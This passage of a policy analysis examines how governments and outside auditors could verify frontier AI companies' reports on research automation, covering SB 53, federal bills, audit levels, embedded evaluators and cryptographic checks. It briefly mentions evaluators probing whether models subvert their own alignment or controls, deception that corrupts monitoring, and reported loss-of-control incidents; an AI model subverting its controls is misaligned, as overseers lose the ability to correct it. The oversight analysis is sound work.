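| ARI blueprint | 10²⁶ operations and $100m a year on training | Measures of research automation and human review | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Proposal |
| SB 53 summaries | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500m | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | In force since January 2026 |
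| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for the stricter duties | Technical documents and incident reports | Documents largely on request, incidents without undue delay | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security measures and test results | Ongoing | Revoked in January 2025 |

### California's first year

The fullest review of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a 13-author study that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in November. It describes the law as a way to avoid choosing between acting early, which may lock in bad policies, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives the government ways to check their claims. The hope is that the evidence will lead to better laws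 later.

Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but most of their advice concerns unfinished work. California still has to settle how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research, which suggests that they don't think the existing summaries are enough for that.

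The summaries are secret, so it is hard for anyone outside the government to judge how useful they have been. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual report until 2027, and that report will cover incidents, using aggregated, anonymized data. After a year, the main evidence from California is that a state can set up a confidential channel and that companies can tolerate it. It is unknown whether officials have learned anything from the summaries that changed a decision.

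ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism applies more strongly to the summaries than to the rest of the law, because keeping them secret gives the press less information.

### What Washington has adopted since October

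By early December 2026, the federal government had not made reporting on automated research mandatory. President Trump favours what he calls self-policing. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have since promised to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have the oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027.

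Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could recommend something stronger. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair, leads it. According to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force adopted its charter in mid-October, and its recommendations are due around the beginning of February. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that it is considering compulsory incident reports. The government would learn from these when something had gone wrong, but not how quickly a company was automating its research while everything seemed to be going well.

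The government can also demand documents after an incident. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. A subpoena can produce far more detail than a quarterly form, but an agency has to know enough to ask for the right documents.

Several bills would go further than the White House has:

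- The FRONTIER Act may soon come closest to ARI's plan. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, along with information about its training. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a review aimed at cyberattacks and at chemical, biological and radiological weapons.
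- Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

Only the first of these is clearly about automated research. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a reporting law. But they will have only 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump could veto what they pass. In September, ARI (2026) and allied groups told the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

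### How the law protects a filed secret

A report to a federal agency normally becomes a federal record, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. ARI relies on the Act's exemptions to keep the filings private. The most relevant is Exemption 4, which lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company.

The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The owner does not have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Exemption 4 therefore probably protects more than trade secret law does, and could well cover a defect rate that was merely embarrassing. If an agency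 plans to release the information, it generally has to notify the company, which can object and then sue.

The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and they must lose their jobs. But prosecutions are rare, and it can be hard to prove which official leaked the information.

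Congress could give AI filings stronger protection than Exemption 4 does. When it created confidential reports for hedge funds after the 2008 financial crisis, it specifically protected them from public records requests, so the SEC does not have to defend each refusal under Exemption 4. The EU's rules on access to documents also protect commercial interests, but unlike Exemption 4, they allow release if there is an overriding public interest.

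None of these protections keeps the filings from Congress. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and the hedge fund law has a similar exception. Members also have constitutional immunity for what they say in debate, so a senator could read a company's figures on the floor without facing prosecution. This could plausibly happen, since Democrats have promised a wave of subpoenas to technology companies. Congressional access might worry a company, but someone who distrusted the executive branch might consider it a useful safeguard.

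### Leaks and theft

Criminal penalties deter officials, but they do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. An office that held figures from every leading developer would be an attractive target. In 2016, for example, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole company reports before publication. According to the SEC, traders made at least $4.1m from the stolen information.

How much a thief could gain depends on what companies have to file. ARI's measures would help a rival plan its spending but not train a model. ARI would also have companies keep the detailed records themselves and let examiners inspect them. This seems a sensible way to limit the damage, since a break-in at the agency would expose only the filed figures.

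Published totals can also reveal secrets, because ARI's rules would cover only a handful of companies. Suppose the annual report shows that three developers use 60,000 chips for autonomous research. A company that uses 20,000 of them knows that its two rivals use 40,000 between them. With only two developers, it would know its rival's exact figure. The government could publish ranges or growth rates instead, or delay the totals until they were less useful. Delay would protect the companies but make the report a poor source of early warning for everyone else.

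### Capture and political misuse

A regulator that depends on companies for information may come to share their views. Confidential filing makes this harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare what officials knew with what they did. Experts also move between government and the companies. One of the Carnegie study's authors now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while one of its advisers is at OpenAI. This is not evidence of wrongdoing. Few people understand the subject, and an agency that refused to hire from this group would probably be incompetent. ARI would restrict such moves for examiners and rotate the examination teams.

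Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that AI companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. This is a better argument against licences than against confidential reports. A company that spent $2m a year on the reports would be spending the equivalent of 2% of the minimum training budget in ARI's plan, which is a trivial sum for the market leaders, and smaller developers would file nothing.

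Political misuse is harder to rule out. ARI itself says that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. An administration with detailed figures on every company could use them to delay one company's model and help another's. It could also ignore a worrying filing because it was inconvenient. The White House has also been secretive about its own rules. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it when CBS reported in September.

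The agency most likely to receive the filings is not well insulated from politics. It is a small division of the Commerce Department, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently become involved in the agency's work, and that the agency's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money.

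Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour giving the government more visibility into automated research but want to avoid creating regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse. A reporting duty with few powers attached fits that aim fairly well. It would also help to send each filing to more than one recipient, such as a congressional committee as well as the Commerce Department, so that no single office could quietly suppress it. But each additional recipient could also leak it, so a law that guards against political misuse will probably protect companies' secrets a little less.

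### Agencies too weak to act

The Commerce Department's centre gets $10m a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and a tenth of what a company would have to spend on training to fall under ARI's rules. It has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

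A small team could read the filings, since six developers would produce 24 quarterly reports a year, plus some reports of material changes. Checking the reports and deciding what to do would take many more people, who would have to understand AI research well enough to question the companies' explanations. ARI's plan assumes dedicated funding and hiring powers that the centre doesn't have. Without them, companies would bear the risk of disclosure and the public would get little benefit.

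Filings have a modest advantage over reviews when the agency responsible is understaffed. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government failed to finish a review within the time allowed, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. If officials read ARI's filings late, they would lose time, but a later administration, a court or Congress could still use the record. This advantage would matter less if progress were very fast.

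### Measures that nobody has yet defined

Auditors would need a definition of autonomous work before they could verify the share of compute spent on it, a measure that ARI's plan calls auditable. In the example above, agents used 20,000 of 100,000 chips. Suppose the experiments that the agents designed and started used another 30,000. One company might count only the chips that ran the agents and report 20%, while another would include the experiments and report 50%. Both figures would be accurate. A company that switched from the first method to the second would report two and a half times as much automation, even if its research had not changed.

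A regulator could take years to settle such questions. Executive Order 14110 avoided some of this delay by setting a temporary compute threshold that applied until the Commerce Department chose its own. Congress could do the same for ARI's measures by writing rough definitions into the law and letting the regulator improve them. Companies would then have to recalculate earlier figures whenever a definition changed, so that officials wouldn't mistake the effect of a new definition for a change in the research.

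## The case for outside auditors and technical proof

A company that decides for itself what counts as autonomous work will often have a reason to prefer one answer, such as a low figure if it fears that officials will intervene or a high one if it is raising money. In the earlier example, the company could report 20% to a regulator by leaving out the experiments that its agents started, and 50% to investors by including them, without saying anything false to either.

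The fear of intervention is reasonable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A company that looks hard for such incidents and records them carefully may be collecting evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

Fines for false statements help only if someone is likely to catch them. Suppose a company could avoid a delay worth $200m by understating how much of its research AI does, and the fine for lying is $500m. Lying is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 40%. A regulator who only reads the company's filings would probably catch a far smaller share of lies. A fine of $1m, the most that California's SB 53 allows, would hardly matter even if the chance of getting caught were much higher.

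### Checking a claim without publishing the secret

An auditor could check the 20% figure against the logs that show which jobs ran on which chips. The auditor would pick jobs at random, find out whether an agent or a person had started each one, and recalculate the share. The auditor could then publish a single sentence, such as "Agents ran on between 18% and 22% of research chips, not counting the experiments they started." Rivals would learn the share but not what any experiment was for. If even the share were too sensitive, the auditor could publish only that the company's filing to the government was accurate.

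Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for granting evaluators access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

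Readers still can't see the underlying evidence, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the auditor has enough access to find a problem and enough independence to report it.

### The frontier auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such audits. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, and his several dozen co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three non-profits that now evaluate OpenAI. They know auditing well, but they also have a professional interest in expanding it.

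Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, not just a single model. An auditor who tests only the flagship product might correctly find it well controlled but miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. They call this portfolio blindness, and it would be a serious mistake for anyone tracking AGI, since the most advanced system is often the one the public can't use.

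Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The auditor's access is cumulative, so each level includes what the lower ones provide.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Available |
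| 2, moderate | Partial access to model internals, compute allocation records, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Tampered hardware, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
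| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs of all computing, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon. Level 4, which they considered infeasible when they wrote, would be strict enough to verify an agreement between countries that expect each other to cheat.

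If a company claimed that agents run on 20% of its chips, a level 1 auditor would mostly take the claim on trust. A level 2 auditor could compare it with the company's allocation records, but a company determined to deceive could leave a whole cluster of chips out of those records. A level 3 auditor would track all the company's computing continuously and should notice a large gap.

The audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, but they aren't meant to measure progress. An auditor could complete a level 2 audit without publishing anything about how much research AI does. Adding that question would probably take little extra work, because the auditor would already have the compute records.

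Several of the proposed rules protect the company's secrets. Auditors would work on its premises or on monitored devices, and only a "clean team" of them would see the most sensitive material, as already happens when companies consider a merger. An auditor who leaked information could face contractual penalties and professional sanctions. In return, the company could not watch the auditor's tests or train its models on them. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted or summarised version.

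Other rules would protect the auditor's independence. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and other members of the team would have to disclose theirs. An auditing firm would avoid relying on one client for much of its income. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict in an industry with so few clients. The firm also could not sell consulting to companies it audits. A body like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. ARI's plan for confidential filings also relies on accredited outside bodies, but the government would send them.

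### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

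The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

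Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The highest tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

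On paper, METR's new terms are better than those for its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Those terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The new terms still fall short of level 3 in the auditing proposal, because METR can't see the models' architecture. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them.

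OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
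- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a research lab, will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards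 exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. It notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, and that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that the programme falls short of Altman's promise but thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and that the work is valuable, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

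Someone trying to track AGI would instead complain that these four assessments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI controls them. None of them, as described, would measure how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI or how quickly that share is growing. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about such models, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the models most likely to be more advanced than those it already knows about. Anthropic, by contrast, let METR analyse unreleased models and publish a figure for how much faster they were improving.

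### Too few auditors

Greater access also gives evaluators more material to examine. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures that regulators have refined over decades. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

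The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests he is right to worry. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and one researcher from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which, they wrote in their report, had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

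A small team can still check a narrow claim well. Six people could probably verify one company's quarterly figure for the share of compute that agents use, especially if the company had to keep its logs in a standard form. They would have much more trouble confirming that nothing important was missing.

### Who pays the auditors, and where they work next

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. They wanted progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, the companies still choose their evaluators, and Anthropic is paying one of the evaluators.

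Transluce has partly addressed this problem by taking no money from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI also controls access, which an evaluator may value as much as money. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which Transluce presumably wants to happen. Their agreement offers some protection, because Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

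A levy on developers would remove more of the auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. If six companies each needed an audit costing $5m a year, a government or independent body could collect $30m, choose the auditors and pay them. That is a small sum for companies that spend billions on compute. But a government could use the choice of auditor for political ends, just as it might misuse confidential filings.

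Companies worry that auditors will learn their methods and then go to work for a rival, since a confidentiality agreement can't make a researcher forget a useful idea. METR is also now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so information could spread even if no one changes jobs. Anthropic's refusal to show METR its model architecture reduces this risk but somewhat limits the audit.

OpenAI lists cooling-off periods among its protocols. These could work quite well because the field moves so quickly. By the earlier estimate, a rival would need about seven months to match a threefold gain in training efficiency on its own, so an auditor who waited a year before joining it would bring it little of that advantage. But California, where the leading American developers are based, won't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a waiting period may need support from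 a law or a professional body. A waiting period also shrinks an already small pool of auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor instead.

The risk is easy to exaggerate. Researchers already take what they know with them when they move between AI companies, and six auditors add little to that flow of information.

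### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Technical methods could reduce how much an auditor needs to see. The simplest is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a record before anyone inspects it. Each week, the company runs its compute log through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint to the auditor. When the auditor visits three months later, the company shows the log and the auditor recalculates the fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the log would change the fingerprint, so a match shows that the log hasn't been altered since the company sent the fingerprint.

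If the record is only a percentage, the company has to mix in a long random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise anyone who obtained the fingerprint could compute one for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which matched.

The company doesn't have to show the whole log. It can combine the fingerprints of a million entries into a single fingerprint, which lets the auditor check any entry using about 20 other fingerprints. If 1% of the entries are false, a random sample of 500 has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one, though the auditor still has to recognise it as false. Commitments take little computing power and are well understood, so a company could start using them for its compute logs almost immediately.

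A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind auditor. The auditor hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't tell them apart would guess right half the time, so 20 correct answers in a row would happen by luck only about once in a million attempts. The auditor becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red.

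In the same way, a company that had committed to its compute log could prove that agents used less than 25% of the total without revealing the exact share or any entry. Some cryptocurrencies have used such proofs for years to show that a payment is valid without revealing the amount. Proving that a company trained a frontier model the way it claims is much harder, because producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself. Researchers have managed this only for much smaller models.

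### Sealed hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't normally read. The company and the auditor agree on a program, such as one that adds up the chips that agents used. The company then supplies its encrypted log, and the program reads it inside the sealed area and releases only the total, so the auditor never sees the log. The chip also produces a signed statement of which program ran, so the auditor knows that the company didn't substitute another.

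The auditor could also use the sealed area to hide test questions from the company, so the company couldn't train its models on them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried tests that protect both sides' secrets in this way, using Nvidia H100 chips and software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in production use.

The approach is therefore closer to practical use than proofs about whole training runs, but it relies on the chip doing what its maker claims. The company usually owns the building where the chip sits, and people with physical access have broken the protection on secure hardware before. At level 4, auditors would destroy some chips to look for tampering.

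### Pooled figures

Companies can also hide their individual figures from a regulator and reveal only the total. Suppose firms A, B and C use 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 chips for autonomous research. Each pair of firms privately agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 25, A and C on 8, and B and C on 20, the result in thousands of chips could look like this:

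| Firm | True figure | Random mask | Number sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +25 − 8 = +17 | 37 |
| B | 30 | −25 − 20 = −45 | −15 |
| C | 40 | +8 + 20 = +28 | 68 |
| Total | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The masks cancel out, so the regulator learns that the three firms use 90,000 chips in total and, if the random numbers are large enough, nothing else. The arithmetic is simple, and the method is ready to use. Employers in Boston have pooled pay data in a similar way to measure the gap between men's and women's earnings without showing anyone their payrolls. The method would suit the industry-wide totals that Chan and colleagues suggest companies report to governments.

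Masks don't protect the firms from one another if the regulator publishes the total, because firm A can subtract its own 20,000 and see that its rivals use a combined 70,000. If A and B share their figures, they can work out C's exactly. Similarly, if a fourth firm joins and the total jumps from 90,000 to 105,000, everyone can guess that the new firm uses about 15,000.

A total can also hide what the regulator most needs to know. The three firms' total would still be 90,000 chips if one used 80,000 and the others 5,000 each. More elaborate methods can reveal the largest of the three figures without revealing the other two or whose it is. The regulator would then learn more about the leader's progress, but so would the leader's rivals if the figure became public.

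A false figure would be very hard to spot, too. If firm C entered 25,000 instead of 40,000, the regulator would see only the total of 75,000. Each firm could send an auditor a commitment to its true figure beforehand, and the auditor could later check a firm at random. This would make pooling much more trustworthy, but someone would have to inspect the firm on site.

### What nobody recorded

These methods can show only that a company has reported its records accurately. Suppose a company logs 100,000 chips, and agents use 20,000 of them. It also rents 20,000 chips through a subsidiary, uses them all for agents and leaves them out of the log. The company could still give a valid proof that agents use less than 25% of the computing in its log, although their real share would be 33% (40,000 of 120,000 chips).

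An auditor could look for the missing chips by comparing the log with purchase records, rental contracts and electricity use. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and admit that it is technically difficult. A falsehood entered in the log on the first day is even harder to find, and a commitment would only preserve it.

An employee might know about the rented chips, or about an agent that did research under a person's name. Brundage and colleagues therefore want protected channels for whistleblowers and, at level 4, rewards for reporting undisclosed compute.

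The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives whistleblowers some protection. They are immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. An employee who believed that a company had lied in a compulsory filing could therefore take the company's real compute figures to a regulator.

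The immunity has several gaps. Automating research quickly isn't illegal, so an employee who was merely alarmed by the pace would probably not qualify. Telling an outside evaluator such as METR normally isn't covered, because it is neither a government official nor a lawyer. Telling a journalist isn't covered either. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into files or stop an employer from firing the employee. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation, but mainly against employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who schedules jobs on the chips might not be protected.

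A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why the gap around evaluators matters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will miss some of the information they most need, whatever the reason for the firings. A law could partly fix this by treating a confidential report to an accredited auditor like a report to an official.

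### The AI 2040 transparency plan

The transparency plan in AI 2040, a scenario about how governments might manage advanced AI, goes well beyond auditing. It assumes a deal between the United States and China to make AI development safe, which each side must be able to verify without trusting the other. Each government would therefore need to see how the other country's developers use their computing power. The plan gives four options for who else sees the research, with very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders.

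| Option | Who sees the research | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone, almost immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, with partly redacted reports for others | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | None |

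Its writers prefer the first option, which would divide information into three tiers. Nobody could directly view the most sensitive tier, which includes model weights and some training data. People working inside the secure data centre could see the rest, including code, experiments and the reasoning of AI systems. Anyone outside could request material from this second tier, and anything that left the data centre would go into a public database.

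To make models harder to steal, the data centre would send out only about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for a share of that bandwidth. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. That is slow enough for someone to notice, but it wouldn't stop a patient thief who disguised the data. The limit does almost nothing to protect algorithms, which can often fit in a short document or a person's memory.

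Filtered transparency is much closer to the audits that companies now allow. Its main weakness is that a fairly small group would have to find every flaw in a safety case, as Kokotajlo feared would happen with secret AGI. The plan leaves open how much to redact from the auditors' reports, so it could range from near-total transparency with light redaction to something close to algorithmic security with heavy redaction.

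The choice between the options depends mainly on whether badly informed regulation is more dangerous than secret projects that copy leaked algorithms. The plan's writers think it is, but they say they aren't security experts and would like such experts to make their own estimates of the leaks. Total transparency would also end most algorithmic trade secrets. The writers consider this an advantage, because a company has much less reason to race for a method its rivals will see at once.

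## What disclosure does to a firm's lead and to the race

AI 2040 argues that companies would race less if they had to share their methods, but Anthropic redacted METR's findings because it feared that better-informed rivals would move faster. Companies also say that disclosure would make them lose their lead. Most of the evidence on that claim comes from other industries, while evidence on the race comes mostly from mathematical models.

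### When patent applications became public

The largest natural experiment on disclosure comes from American patent law. Until 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Opponents included 26 Nobel laureates, who told the Senate that the change would harm inventors and stifle the flow of inventions.

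Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, measured the law's effects using 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003, each with a "twin" at the European Patent Office for the same invention. Europe already published patent applications after 18 months, so the law changed only how the American twin was treated. Comparing twins before and after the law therefore controls for the quality of the invention.

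Because of the law, later patents cited the American twins 14.7% more over the ten years after publication. The average wait for early citations fell by 25% to 29%. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer firms were unknowingly doing the same research.

Firms raised their research spending after the law made patent applications public sooner, which suggests that publication did not destroy the reward for inventing. The law most affected firms in fields with slow patent examiners. A firm with one standard deviation more exposure, equal to publication about 16 months sooner, increased its R&D by 4%. Hegde and colleagues compare this to the effect of raising the federal R&D tax credit by 6 to 16 percentage points.

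An average increase can hide losses at some firms. Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, studied the same law but measured the effect of rivals' disclosures separately from the effect of a firm's own. Firms innovated more when their rivals revealed more, and less when their own inventions became visible to competitors. Disclosure therefore does seem to hurt the company that discloses, but a rule that covers everyone also lets that company learn from its rivals, a benefit it wouldn't get by disclosing alone. The leader probably fares worst under such a rule, because it already knows more than its rivals.

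### Why patents are only a rough guide

Inventors who lost their secrecy under the 1999 law could still get a patent and claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention between publication and the grant. An AI company that had to publish a secret training method would have neither protection. Applicants could also keep the old secrecy by giving up foreign patents, so some of those with the most to lose could avoid early disclosure.

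The comparison with European twins is also limited because Europe published those inventions after 18 months anyway. It measures the effect of American publication on inventions that were already public in Europe, so Hegde and colleagues call their estimates conservative. Rivals would presumably learn much more from the first publication of a real secret, and its owner would lose more.

Patent publication can also help the company that discloses its invention, in a way that wouldn't apply to AI companies. Hegde and Luo's *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that after the law took effect, biomedical companies licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner. Unlike Arrow's seller, a patent applicant can show a discovery to a buyer without giving it away, because the buyer will still need a licence once the patent is granted.

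Eighteen months is also a long time in AI. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it improves 16-fold in that time, and most methods would be standard or obsolete by the time the company published them. Such a rule would do an AI company little harm, but it would be nearly useless for tracking AGI. Publication within weeks would be more useful and more harmful to the company, but we can't tell from the patent studies by how much.

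### What companies do to keep figures secret

Much of what AI companies would have to report is summary figures, so studies of ordinary corporate reports are a closer comparison than the patent studies, which are about inventions.

Listed American companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, but they can redact terms that would harm the company if rivals saw them. Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016) found that nearly 40% of companies going public redacted something, and that these companies sold their shares at a larger discount. Accepting this cost to keep the terms private suggests that they expected rivals to use the information, though some may have redacted because their lawyers were cautious or to hide a bad deal.

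Changes in trade secret law provide similar evidence. Courts in some states adopted a doctrine that lets a company stop a former employee from taking a job that would inevitably involve using its secrets. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) compared companies in states that adopted the doctrine at different times, and found that companies named fewer of their customers in annual reports after adoption. Presumably companies benefit more from keeping a secret out of print if departing staff can't take it to a rival.

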